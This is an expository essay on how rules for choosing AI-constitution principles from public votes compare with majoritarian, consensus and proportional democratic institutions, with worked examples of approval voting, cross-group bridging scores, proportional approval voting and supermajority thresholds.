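# Majoritarian, consensus and proportional democracy as models for choosing AI principles from public input

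## Three models of democracy, and how public votes become rules for an AI

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask the public how AI systems should behave and to use the answers in training. Some of these exercises produce an AI constitution, a written list of principles that developers train a language model to follow. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, producing far more statements than the list can include. These exercises therefore need a statement-selection rule, the procedure that turns the votes into a short list of adopted statements.

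Political scientists have long studied the similar problem of how a population that disagrees can make decisions that bind everyone. Democracies have let the majority decide, required agreement across groups, or given each group its share. Scholars have documented fairly well how countries fare under these arrangements, but hardly anyone has applied that record to choosing AI principles. Each step from a democratic institution to a selection rule is therefore an inference by analogy, and some of these inferences may fail.

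### Who governs when people disagree

Arend Lijphart's *Patterns of Democracy* (2012) is the usual starting point. Lijphart takes the phrase "government by and for the people" and asks who should govern, and whose interests the government should serve, when the people want different things. One answer is the majority. Majoritarian democracy concentrates power in a bare majority, often only a plurality, and leaves the losers to oppose. Britain is the standard example. Lijphart accepts that this answer has appeal, because government by a majority is clearly closer to the democratic ideal than government by a minority. His other answer is as many people as possible. Consensus democracy treats a majority as the minimum and tries to enlarge it through broad coalitions, bargaining and the division of power among several bodies. Switzerland comes closest to the pure type.

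Lijphart draws on the economist Arthur Lewis for his case against bare majorities. Lewis argued in 1965 that democracy primarily means that everyone affected by a decision should have a chance to take part in making it, directly or through representatives. Its secondary meaning is that the majority's will prevails. Lewis held that letting the winners take every decision while the losers may only criticise violates the primary meaning. Majoritarians reply that the losers may win next time, and that where the parties stand close together, the winners' policies serve the losers tolerably well. Lijphart accepts both replies for fairly homogeneous countries but rejects them for sharply divided ones, where the same group can lose for decades, as Catholics in Northern Ireland did from 1921 to 1972.

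Neither reply applies directly to AI principles. If a developer consults the public only once, a losing group has no next election. Whether the winners' principles would also serve the losers depends on how much the participants disagree, which varies by public and topic.

Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, distinguishes consensus, which is general agreement and belongs to a country's political culture, from consensus democracy, which is a set of institutions. Critics had objected that his consensus democracies often lacked consensus. He conceded this but kept the term, arguing that such institutions can produce as much agreement as possible where little arises by itself. A selection rule that scores agreement across groups is more modest, since it only identifies statements on which people already agree, without requiring anyone to bargain or compromise.

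Proportional representation (PR) is narrower than either model. It is a family of election rules that give each party or group seats in proportion to its votes, whereas plurality voting tends to overrepresent large parties. Lijphart counts PR as one of ten traits that distinguish consensus democracies, and in *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004) he recommends it as part of a package that also includes parliamentary government and a power-sharing cabinet. PR also makes coalitions more likely, because it lets more parties into parliament and a single party then rarely holds a majority. Writers have sometimes used "proportional" and "consensus" to mean much the same alternative to majoritarian democracy.

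Even in politics the overlap is incomplete, because a parliament with proportional seats can still pass laws by half the members plus one. McGann and Latner (2013) argue in *The Calculus of Consensus Democracy* that consensus democracy is the simplest form of democracy, not a special form marked by mutual vetoes. *Consensus Without Veto-Players* finds the concept problematic in terms of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences. According to the *Handbook of comparative political institutions*, Ganghof regards both of Lijphart's poles as majoritarian.

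When people select statements instead of representatives, proportionality and consensus can require different results. Suppose a fifth of the participants want a principle that everyone else rejects, and the list has room for five. A proportional rule can include that principle, but a rule that requires agreement across groups will drop it. In a parliament, the two processes happen in sequence. PR admits the group's delegates, and coalition talks then moderate their demands or trade them for something else. If votes on statements go straight to a final list, there is no later stage for negotiation, so the selection rule has to replace both the election and the coalition talks, and it cannot fully do both. This is an inference from the analogy with parliament, but it affects nearly every comparison between a selection rule and a democratic institution.

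Two further arrangements come from countries with deep ethnic, religious or linguistic divisions. Consociational power-sharing is government by all the main groups together. In *Consociationalism and Centripetalism*, Bogaards (2019) lists its parts as a grand coalition of the groups' leaders, proportionality, autonomy for each group, and mutual vetoes over vital interests. Belgium has such a veto for laws on the powers of its regions and language communities, which need two-thirds of each house and majorities of both the Dutch-speaking and the French-speaking members. Lijphart developed the consociational idea before he broadened it into consensus democracy, and people still confuse the two. In 1989 he called consociationalism "the stronger medicine" because it requires broad power-sharing, while consensus institutions only encourage it (quoted in reading notes at adambrown.info). Bogaards,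 Helms and Lijphart, in *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, warn against using the word for power-sharing in general.

Centripetal institutions are election rules that keep majority rule but make candidates seek votes outside their own group, so that moderates have a reason to compromise before the election. Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, gives the example of Nigeria, where a winning presidential candidate needs support spread across two-thirds of the states. Bogaards finds this approach mixed with the consociational one in several countries, including Northern Ireland and Burundi, although textbooks contrast the two.

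### From votes to a written constitution

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the whole process, from public votes to a trained model, in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They worked at the Collective Intelligence Project and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of their steps would recur in any similar exercise.

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company to mirror the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had run into data problems. Participants read that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot, and saw 21 seed statements as examples. Each had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators rewrote some and removed those that were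 repetitive, hateful, irrelevant or too garbled to understand. They also removed proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. After moderation 275 statements remained, so the researchers had already done much of the selecting by their own judgement before they applied any formal rule.

The votes go into a table with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. A small invented piece of such a table might look like this:

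| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Statement 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | agree | | | disagree | |
| Participant B | | agree | pass | | |
| Participant C | disagree | | | | agree |
| Participant D | | agree | | | |

Huang and colleagues collected 38,252 votes. Even if all of these were on the 275 statements that were kept, they would fill only about 14 per cent of a table with a row for each of the 1,002 participants and a column for each statement. Nobody knows what most participants thought of most statements, so every selection rule has to work around the missing votes.

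Huang and colleagues then selected the statements with the highest agreement across opinion groups, which are clusters of participants who vote alike. Three people independently merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea would not gain weight merely because several participants had submitted it, and settled their differences by discussion. The team also reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This wording suits Constitutional AI, the training method they used. In this method, a model generates pairs of responses, judges them against the written principles, and is trained on its judgements.

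It is uncertain how firmly the finished list governs the model. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and they left it to the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows a specific principle. Public votes on AI principles have also so far been closer to advice than to a parliament's vote, which makes law. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks public processes by how much power the organiser gives up, from informing a decision to binding the organiser, and describes the Anthropic exercise as one that informed model development. One clause from that exercise was used to train a deployed model.

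Huang and colleagues collected their votes on a modified version of Polis, an open-source web application. Its builders, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), explain in *Polis* that participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. The software codes these as +1, −1 and 0. To find opinion groups, it provisionally fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement, reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted similarly lie close together, and divides the map into two to five clusters. It leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes. The best-known use of Polis was the Taiwanese government's consultation on regulating Uber.

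Polis orders statements only partly at random. It shows a statement more often if it is new, if people have tended to agree with it and not to pass, or if votes on it help to place participants on the map. The blanks in the table are therefore not a random sample. For example, a statement that early voters disliked may collect few later votes.

Remesh, a platform that companies, governments and the United Nations have used, handles missing votes differently. Participants answer an open question in their own words and vote on some of the other answers, and a statistical model predicts the rest of their votes. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, put the reported accuracy of these predictions at 75 to 80 per cent. With a table as sparse as the one above, most of the votes that decide the outcome would be predictions. Unlike Polis, which finds groups in the votes,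 Remesh has organisers define them beforehand by demographic traits. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) applies the platform to policy drafts. A representative sample learns about an issue, comments on a draft and gives reasons for and against it, and the organisers then assemble a diverse set of the most widely shared reasons on each side.

### The same votes, different lists

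Revel and Pénigaud give an example with two parties. In it, 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans approve of statement A, while 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans approve of statement B. If the parties are equally large, A has 45 per cent support overall and B has 32.5, so a rule that ranks statements by overall support puts A first. With the same votes, a rule that ranks them by support in whichever party approves less puts B first, because 30 is more than 10.

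A proportional rule can produce a different result from both majoritarian and consensus rules. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a website that must highlight three comments for six users, some red and some blue. If it picks the comments with the broadest approval across the two colours, only two users like anything on the list. The other four are a red pair and a blue pair, and each pair has a comment it agrees on. Each pair is also a third of the users, which is enough to claim one of the three places. A proportional rule changes the list to give both pairs some representation. Revel and colleagues acknowledge research linking cross-group approval to less toxic and more informative comments, but they worry that selecting for it may favour moderate comments and leave people with more ideological views unrepresented.

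Designing a selection rule thus means deciding what makes an opinion representative. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, point out that platforms build this decision into their software and typically do not show it to participants. When they compared several rules on real Remesh data, none was best on every democratic criterion. Choosing a rule is more like choosing an electoral system than holding an election, and in that sense it is a constitutional choice.

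Huang and colleagues list their aggregation method among the "researcher degrees of freedom" in their study, and they chose a cross-group score partly to protect against a tyranny of the majority. Yet *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the same exercise as "a kind of rule by the majority". That description fits the adopted statements, since a statement with high approval in every group also has a majority overall, but not the selection rule, because a statement with a comfortable majority could still fail if one group disliked it.

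Horowitz observes that groups negotiating a constitution usually believe they can foresee which institutions will favour them, so majorities want majority rule and minorities want guarantees against it. Participants in Huang and colleagues' exercise voted on statements but did not negotiate the rule for turning votes into principles, which the researchers chose. A developer who chooses the rule after the votes are in can compare the lists that different rules would produce and keep the one it prefers, which is close to writing the principles itself.

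## Theory: what three kinds of selection rule choose from the same votes

A list of principles is closer to an elected committee than to a single election winner. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison exact by treating statements as candidates, a vote of "agree" as an approval, and a list of k statements as a committee with k members. Economists and computer scientists have long studied such elections, and their definitions and proofs also apply to lists of statements. But a voter in this model can only approve a statement or not, so someone who is indifferent to it counts the same as someone who detests it.

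The rules give different results even in a small invented case. A hundred participants must choose four principles from ten statements. Seventy participants belong to group A and thirty to group B, and they approve the statements as follows.

| Statements | Approvers in A (of 70) | Approvers in B (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3, a4 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| b1, b2 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| c1, c2, c3, c4 | 35 | 15 | 50 |

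The same 35 members of A and the same 15 members of B approve all four c statements. Everyone has voted on every statement, which never happens in a real exercise.

### Counting everyone together

The simplest rule ignores the groups. It counts approvals and takes the k statements that have the most:

score(x) = number of participants who approve x

Voting theorists call this approval voting. In the example it selects a1, a2, a3 and a4, none of which the 30 members of B approve. Halpern and colleagues point out that even when 51 per cent of participants agree with one set of comments and 49 per cent with another, only the first set appears. They identify this rule with a list in Polis that shows the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. Polis has a second procedure, meant to correct for this exclusion of minorities, that picks out comments that distinguish each opinion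 group from the others.

Some exercises have people rank statements instead of approving them. Fish, Gölz and colleagues, in *Generative Social Choice*, mention a 2024 system by Tessler and colleagues in which a language model drafts candidate consensus statements and a voting rule devised by Markus Schulze combines the rankings. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, starts from head-to-head contests. For each pair of statements x and y, N[x,y] is the number of people who rank x above y. The results can run in a circle, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x, so the rule looks at chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, and P[x,y] is the strength of the strongest chain leading from x to y. Then:

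x finishes above y if P[x,y] > P[y,x]

One of Schulze's examples has 21 voters and four options. Option c beats d by 12 votes to 9, but d beats b by 19 to 2, b beats a by 13 to 8, and a beats c by 14 to 7. These last three wins form a chain from d to c, and the weakest of them has 13 votes. No chain from c to d is stronger than 12 votes, so Schulze's method ranks d above c even though c beats d directly. It also ranks d above a and b.

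The chains matter only when there are circles; otherwise the rule follows majorities. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) states that a candidate who beats every other one head to head, known as a Condorcet winner, is always the only Schulze winner. An option that more than half the voters rank first must be a Condorcet winner, so a bare majority that agrees on its favourite decides the result however everyone else votes.

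The same holds for a majority that agrees on a set of favourites. If more than half the voters rank some set of statements above all the rest, in whatever order, every statement in the set beats every statement outside it. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (2021) defines the Smith set as the smallest set of candidates who beat everyone outside it, and Schulze proves that his method's winner always belongs to it. The winner therefore comes from the majority's set, a property called mutual majority. If the 70 members of A rank the four a statements above the others, those four take the first four places however B votes.

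With agree-or-disagree votes, Schulze's rule ranks options in the same order as a plain count of approvals. In its head-to-head contests, x beats y when more people approve x but not y than approve y but not x, and x then also has more approvals in total.

Schulze writes that a good method for choosing one winner keeps the number of "overruled" voters low. That is a sensible aim for a single decision, but if four places go to the top four statements, the same voters can be overruled four times. His rule also prevents clones, or near-copies of an option, from changing which idea comes first, but copies of the leading statement finish next to it and can fill the remaining places. Merging duplicates by hand, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids this.

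The simpler version of Schulze's method is majoritarian because it fills every place from one head-to-head ranking, not because it uses ranked ballots. Schulze also builds a proportional system with ranked ballots, a form of the single transferable vote, from the same kind of chains.

### Scoring each group separately

Cross-group rules replace the total with a rate for each group. Let r₁(x), r₂(x) and so on be the shares of groups 1, 2 and so on that approve statement x. Group-aware consensus, the Polis score, multiplies them:

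product(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × r_G(x), for G groups

Minimum-group approval takes the lowest:

minimum(x) = the smallest of r₁(x), r₂(x), …, r_G(x)

*The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, attributes the second formula to Remesh. In the example, every a and b statement has a rate of 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so its product and minimum are both 0. Each c statement has a rate of 0.5 in both groups, so its product is 0.25 and its minimum is 0.5. Both rules therefore select c1 to c4.

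Half the participants, 35 from A and 15 from B, approve nothing on that list, whereas the majority rule left out only 30. This is an awkward result for a rule meant to protect people from being outvoted, but it follows from the formula, which scores each statement separately and doesn't account for whether the same people approve all four.

Polis adjusts the rates before it multiplies them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the explanation published by the nonprofit behind Polis, recommends this estimate for each group:

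r = (number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

A group that has not voted on a statement thus gets a rate of one half, and a group whose only vote is "agree" gets two thirds instead of 1. When everyone votes, the adjustment changes little. In the example, a1 scores 71/72 × 1/32, or about 0.03, and the c statements still come first. The adjustment matters more in a small group that has cast few votes, because it pulls the rate towards one half.

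The Computational Democracy Project presents the score as a counter to the "tyranny of the majority". A small group united against a statement can keep its score low even when all the other groups support it unanimously, which gives the small group nearly the effect of a veto. A statement with 70 to 80 per cent support in every group is likely to score higher than one that a couple of large groups favour.

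The product and the minimum give the same result in the example, but they can differ in other cases. Blair and colleagues take two groups, of 70 and 30 people, and a statement with 60 approvers, and vary how many of the approvers come from each group.

| Approvers | Rate in the larger group | Rate in the smaller group | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 and 18 | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
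| 30 and 30 | 43% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, while the product is highest when both supply the same number of approvers. For any given pair of groups, the product rises and falls with the number of pairs of approvers that can be formed across the divide. With groups of 70 and 30, a statement that 30 people in each group approve makes 900 such pairs (30 × 30), and one that 60 per cent of each group approves makes 756 (42 × 18). The product therefore ranks the first statement higher, although most of the larger group does not approve it. Blair and colleagues call the product's aim "connectivity" and the minimum's aim "proportionality", by which they mean equal rates of approval, not a share of the places for each group.

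Their next example keeps 30 approvers in each group and changes only the sizes of the groups. With groups of 70 and 30 the product is 0.43, and with two groups of 50 it is 0.36. The first score is higher because the 40 people who do not approve are all in one group. That ranking is debatable, since a solid bloc of dissatisfied people may be more worrying than scattered ones. Blair and colleagues leave the question open and propose scores that ignore which groups the non-approvers are in.

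The product also falls as the number of groups rises. A statement that 90 per cent of every group approves scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with two groups and only 0.59 with five, while the minimum across groups stays at 0.9. So a fixed pass mark becomes stricter whenever the software finds more groups. To reach a product of 0.5, a statement needs about 71 per cent approval in each group when there are two groups, and about 87 per cent when there are five.

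Even without a pass mark, the number of groups can change the order, so how the software finds the groups is part of the rule. Suppose x has rates of 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, while y has 0.6 and 0.7. The product of the rates is 0.45 for x and 0.42 for y, so x ranks first. If the software splits B into two subgroups that vote alike, B's rate is counted twice, and y ranks first with 0.29 to x's 0.23. Ranking by the minimum rate puts y first in both cases.

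Counting everyone together and taking the lowest group rate are the two ends of one scale. Blair and colleagues describe a family of averages for two groups, where w is the first group's share of the participants and p is a number no greater than 1:

average(x) = (w × r₁(x)^p + (1 − w) × r₂(x)^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the overall approval rate. As p falls, the less favourable group counts for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, only that group counts. In the 100-person example, a1 leads c1 by 0.70 to 0.50 when p = 1, but at p = ½ they are almost level, at 0.49 and 0.50. An intermediate p can therefore provide a compromise between majority rule and cross-group agreement, but anyone who wants that compromise must justify the value they choose.

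Blair and colleagues object more generally to relying on a single division of the participants, and one of their alternatives needs no groups. It takes every pair of people who approve a statement, finds the fraction of all statements on which the two voted differently, and adds up these fractions. Applied to the 100 people, this measure reverses the cross-group result. Among a1's approvers, 1,225 pairs disagree about the four c statements out of ten, for a total of 490. Among c1's approvers, 525 pairs disagree about the six a and b statements, for a total of 315. a1 scores higher because the measure also counts disagreement over the c statements, which split each group in half, and a1 has approvers on both sides of that split.

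### Giving each large group a share

Proportional rules evaluate the list as a whole. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduced their basic standard, justified representation. If n people choose k statements, then in any group of n/k people who all approve a particular statement, at least one must approve a statement that is chosen. The threshold is n/k because k places among n people come to one place for every n/k people, which here is one for every 25.

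Aziz and colleagues give a quick test. A list fails if any statement has at least n/k approvers who approve nothing on the list.

The majority list, a1 to a4, fails because 30 people approve b1 but nothing on the list. The cross-group list, c1 to c4, also fails, because 35 members of A approve a1 but none of the c statements. The 15 members of B who also approve none of the c statements have no claim, because they are fewer than 25. Half of A, the larger group, is therefore left unrepresented because the cross-group list contains only statements that the other half shares with B.

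Approval voting can fail this test whenever the list has three or more places. Proportional approval voting always passes it. Under this rule a person with j approved statements on the list contributes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j

to the list's score, and the list with the highest total wins. A person's first approved statement adds 1, the second a half, the third a third. In the example the best list has three a statements and one b. Each member of A contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, and each member of B contributes 1, so the total is 70 × 1.833 + 30 × 1 = 158.33.

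| Rule | List | Proportional score | People with nothing | Justified representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | a1, a2, a3, a4 | 145.83 | 30 | fails |
| Product or minimum | c1, c2, c3, c4 | 104.17 | 50 | fails |
| Proportional approval voting | three a's, one b | 158.33 | 0 | holds |

The division is three to one because a fourth a statement would add a quarter for each of 70 people, or 17.5, while the first b adds 30. A second b would add only 15, less than the 23.3 that the third a adds. The d'Hondt method, which many countries use to share out parliamentary seats among parties, divides each group's size by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the places to the largest results. Proportional approval voting gives the same division as d'Hondt when participants vote in separate blocs, as A and B do over the a's and b's.

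Aziz and colleagues prove that the rule always satisfies justified representation. Suppose n/k people all approve some statement, but the list contains nothing they approve. Adding that statement would raise the score by at least n/k. For a person with j approved statements on the list, removing any one of them lowers the score by 1/j, so the losses from removing each in turn add up to 1. At most n − n/k people have an approved statement on the list, so the average loss per statement is less than n/k. Swapping the least valuable statement for the missing one therefore gives a higher score, so the original list was not the best. In the example, removing one c from the list of four lowers the score by 12.5, and putting a1 in its place raises it by 43.75.

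Changing the fractions changes the rule. If every approved statement counted 1, the rule would be approval voting. If only the first counted, the rule would maximise the number of people with at least one approved statement on the list and do nothing more for large groups. Aziz and colleagues show that the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is an upper limit: if a person's j-th approved statement counts for more than 1/j, for even one j, the guarantee fails for some set of votes.

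The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed the rule in 1895, along with a simpler version that adds one statement at a time. Sweden used the simpler version briefly in the early 1900s. It avoids searching for the best list, which can be computationally hard, but it can fail justified representation on lists of six or more statements. Halpern and colleagues instead start from any list and keep making swaps that raise the score. This method runs quickly and keeps the guarantee.

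Justified representation is a weak requirement. A list of a1, b1, b2 and c1 meets it because everyone approves at least one statement on the list, even though B, with 30 people, has two statements of its own and A, with 70, has one. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is satisfied for a deserving group if just one member approves something on the list. They found that in practice it still left more people with a comment they approved.

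Two standards are stricter. Extended justified representation, also due to Aziz and colleagues, covers larger groups. If a group is large enough for two places and agrees on two statements, at least one member must approve two statements on the list, and so on for larger numbers. Proportional approval voting satisfies this as well. Balanced justified representation, due to Fish and colleagues, instead assigns each person to one statement, with the same number of people assigned to each. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) shows why the balance matters with an example in which nine people hold an opinion and a tenth holds the opposite. A summary that gives each opinion the same space can pass the weaker standard, even though it misleads anyone who takes it to reflect the group's views. The balanced standard requires nine tenths of the space to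 go to the majority opinion.

The three kinds of rule differ only where people disagree. If all 100 participants approved the four c statements, each would have 100 approvals and a score of 1 from both the product and the minimum, and a list of the four would earn the highest possible proportional score, 208.33. When agreement is less than unanimous, the proportional rule moves towards the shared statements more slowly than the others. If the same 80 per cent of each group approve all four c's, the most-approvals rule now selects all four, since each c has 80 approvals and each a has 70. The cross-group rules also select all four, but proportional approval voting selects three c's and one a. Replacing the fourth c with an a gives 14 members of A their first approved statement, which adds 14 to the score, and takes a fourth approved statement from 24 members of B, which subtracts only 6. Both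 lists satisfy justified representation.

Proportional rules also need more information. Counting approvals requires only an estimate of each statement's support, and cross-group rules require the same estimate within each group. A proportional rule depends on which statements the same people approve. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with three statements and two places to fill. Half the participants approve only the first statement, and the other half approve the second and third, so each statement has 50 per cent support. Unless some participants vote on more than one of the statements, the organiser cannot tell that choosing the second and third would leave half the participants without a statement they approve.

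The difficulty is serious when votes are sparse. In the Taiwanese ride-sharing consultation, participants voted on about 5 per cent of the comments on average. Halpern and colleagues prove that if an organiser decides in advance which statements to show to whom, the number of participants needed for justified representation can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. They propose instead showing newcomers the statements that look promising based on earlier votes. A proportional rule is therefore hard to apply afterwards to votes collected for another purpose.

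### Which institution each rule resembles

Choosing the statements with the most approvals resembles a winner-take-all election in which the whole electorate fills several seats and one bloc can win them all. In the example, the majority gets every statement on the list, much as Lijphart's majoritarian model concentrates power in the majority. The rule is in one way harsher on minorities than British elections are. Britain elects its parliament by plurality in hundreds of districts, so a minority that lives close together wins some seats and can oppose the majority from inside parliament. Votes on statements are all counted together, so a minority can end up with no statements on the list and no comparable way to oppose the majority.

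The rule may be milder in another respect, because participants judge each statement separately rather than choosing a party with a whole programme. If the people who lose on one statement are in the majority on the next, nobody loses every time. This cannot happen in the 100-person example, because A votes as a bloc on the a statements. The case against majority selection depends heavily on whether real participants vote in blocs, which is an empirical question.

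The closest counterpart to cross-group scoring is a centripetal election, such as Nigeria's presidential contest, because both are meant to reward appeal beyond one's own side. Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) gives this comparison some direct support. It describes ranking online posts by engagement as "centrifugal", because such ranking divides users, and uses "centripetal ranking" for an alternative that favours content people on different sides respond to well. It also notes that elections fit its definition of a ranking system.

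The reward works in centripetal elections because candidates know the rule and want to win. Ovadya makes a similar argument about platforms, where politicians and journalists adapt over time to whatever brings them attention. But people who write statements for a one-off exercise to collect AI principles have little to gain and may not know how the organisers will score what they write. The rule then selects moderate statements that somebody happened to write, without giving anybody a reason to write more of them.

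Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe a partial exception. When Polis displays the statements with the most agreement across groups, participants can suggest variations that attract broader support. This requires the conversation to stay open after the first results appear. Ovadya and Thorburn also define bridging as an increase in mutual understanding and trust across divides. A high product or minimum shows that people in different groups already agree, which is at most an indirect sign that understanding and trust have increased.

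Cross-group scores also resemble parity, which gives groups equal weight whatever their size. Schulze briefly mentions the standard example, the US Senate, where every state has the same voting power regardless of its population. Both the product and the minimum give A and B equal weight. For a c statement in the example, one more approver in B raises the product by a fifteenth, while one more in A raises it by a thirty-fifth, so a member of the smaller group counts for more than twice as much.

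The Senate gives equal representation to states, which exist before any vote and have their own governments. Opinion groups are derived from the votes themselves, so a different clustering method could give extra weight to different people. The Senate also decides most questions by majority vote, so a few states cannot stop a bill that most senators support, whereas a single opinion group can give a statement a low score by rejecting it almost unanimously.

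The analogy with democracy is formally strongest for proportional approval voting, which reproduces a method used to allocate parliamentary seats when voters form separate blocs. It improves on party-list elections in one way, because nobody has to define the parties. Any large enough group of people who approve of the same thing has a claim to representation, and these groups can differ by topic. Revel and colleagues count this among the standard's advantages for online platforms, which then need no demographic labels.

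Unlike parties in a parliament, the statements on a list don't go through coalition talks. A group that gets a quarter of the places on the list may not get a quarter of the influence, because one broad principle may affect far more of a model's answers than three narrow ones. The statements may also contradict each other. Boehmer and colleagues accept this for their summaries, where conflicting statements represent different people, and a contradictory summary may be more accurate than a consistent one. But a model trained on two contradictory principles still has to give one answer, so a rule suited to describing what the public thinks may be poorly suited to writing instructions for a model.

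## Theory: supermajority thresholds and minority vetoes

The selection rules described so far fill a fixed number of places, so leaving out one statement makes room for another. An organiser can instead set a threshold of support and adopt every statement that reaches it, however many there are. The organiser must then decide how high to set the threshold and whether a minority may block a statement that reaches it.

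### Half, or more than half

The classic argument for simple majority rule is a theorem in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952). It concerns a choice between two options, where each person prefers one or is indifferent. Simple majority rule is the only rule with all four of these properties: it always gives a result, even if that result is a tie; it treats all voters alike (anonymity); it treats both options alike, so reversing everyone's preference reverses the result (neutrality); and one person's change of mind breaks a tie (positive responsiveness). A two-thirds rule for adopting a principle fails neutrality. If 60 people support the principle and 40 oppose it, it is not adopted, and it is still not adopted if the two sides switch.

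May's theorem applies to a vote on whether to adopt one statement, because that is a choice between two options. It doesn't cover choosing a short list from hundreds of statements. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2006) extends May's conditions to more than two options and arrives at plurality rule.

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considered which voting rule would best serve a committee member who does not know which proposals will come up. The member is disappointed when a proposal she supports fails or one she opposes passes. Rae concluded that simple majority rule makes disappointment least likely. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved this on the assumption that members vote independently.

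In a committee of five where each member is equally likely to vote for or against, a member's chances of disappointment are:

| Votes needed | She votes for, it fails | She votes against, it passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5/32 | 5/32 | 10/32 |
| 4 of 5 | 11/32 | 1/32 | 12/32 |
| 5 of 5 | 15/32 | 0 | 15/32 |

Supermajority rules produce a different result from simple majority rule only when a majority is in favour but falls short of the required threshold, and in those cases more people lose than win.

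Rae assumed that unwanted change is as bad as the lack of wanted change, but noted that a conservative would probably mind unwanted change more. In his framework, an organiser who sets a pass mark is implicitly judging how much worse unwanted change is. If an unwanted principle is w times as bad as the lack of a wanted one, adopting a principle does less harm than rejecting it only when its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than w to one. A two-thirds mark therefore suits someone who thinks an unwanted principle is twice as bad, and an 80 per cent mark suits someone who thinks it is four times as bad.

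The assumption of independent voting matters too, because it gives every member the same chance of getting their way. In the 100-person example from the previous section, each majority vote on the four a statements disappoints only 30 people, but they are always the members of B.

The best-known case for stricter rules is *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They distinguish two costs that a person can expect from collective decisions: external costs, which are the harm done to her by others' decisions, and decision-making costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement. As more people have to agree, external costs fall, reaching zero at unanimity, when she can refuse anything that would harm her. Decision-making costs rise, steeply near unanimity, because anyone whose consent is essential can hold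 out for a better deal. A rational person wants the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

This reasoning gives no special status to a threshold of one half, and Buchanan and Tullock remark that 51 per cent does not seem much better than 49. When a decision could take away people's rights or property, they expect a rational person to want a rule close to unanimity. Rae doubted that the two costs can be measured on one scale.

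When people vote on statements, nobody bargains, and software can check for 90 per cent agreement as easily as for 51, so most of the effort of reaching agreement disappears. This seems to favour a very high pass mark, although Buchanan and Tullock also count the loss when people never reach worthwhile agreements. For AI principles, that loss comes from doing without a rule that most participants wanted, and its size depends on how the model behaves without the rule.

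Buchanan and Tullock also limit their argument to people who cannot predict which side they will be on. They say it has little relevance to a society sharply divided into classes or into racial, religious or ethnic groups, where one predictable coalition already has the advantage. Yet constitution-makers adopt minority vetoes most often in such societies.

### Whom a stricter rule protects

When a proposal falls short of a supermajority, the status quo continues, which benefits the people who prefer it, whether or not they are weak. McGann (2002) goes further in *The Tyranny of the Super Majority*, arguing that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any stricter rule.

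One of his examples has eight voters. Three want outcome a, three want b and two want c, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own. If five votes are enough, any two of the three groups can pass a proposal, so the two voters who want c are as useful as allies as either larger group. If six are needed, the a and b groups can pass a proposal together, but neither can do so with only the c group. The smallest group therefore loses all its bargaining power under a rule that sounds more protective. If seven are needed, all three groups have to take part in any change, and whoever had influence when the status quo came about keeps the benefit.

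McGann's general proof considers the outcomes that a person cannot overturn even with allies. A coalition large enough to overturn an outcome under a high vote requirement is also large enough under a lower one, so raising the requirement can add to these outcomes but never remove any. Someone who does not know what position she will hold in society, and who wants her worst case to be as good as possible, should therefore choose the lowest requirement that still gives consistent decisions, which is a simple majority.

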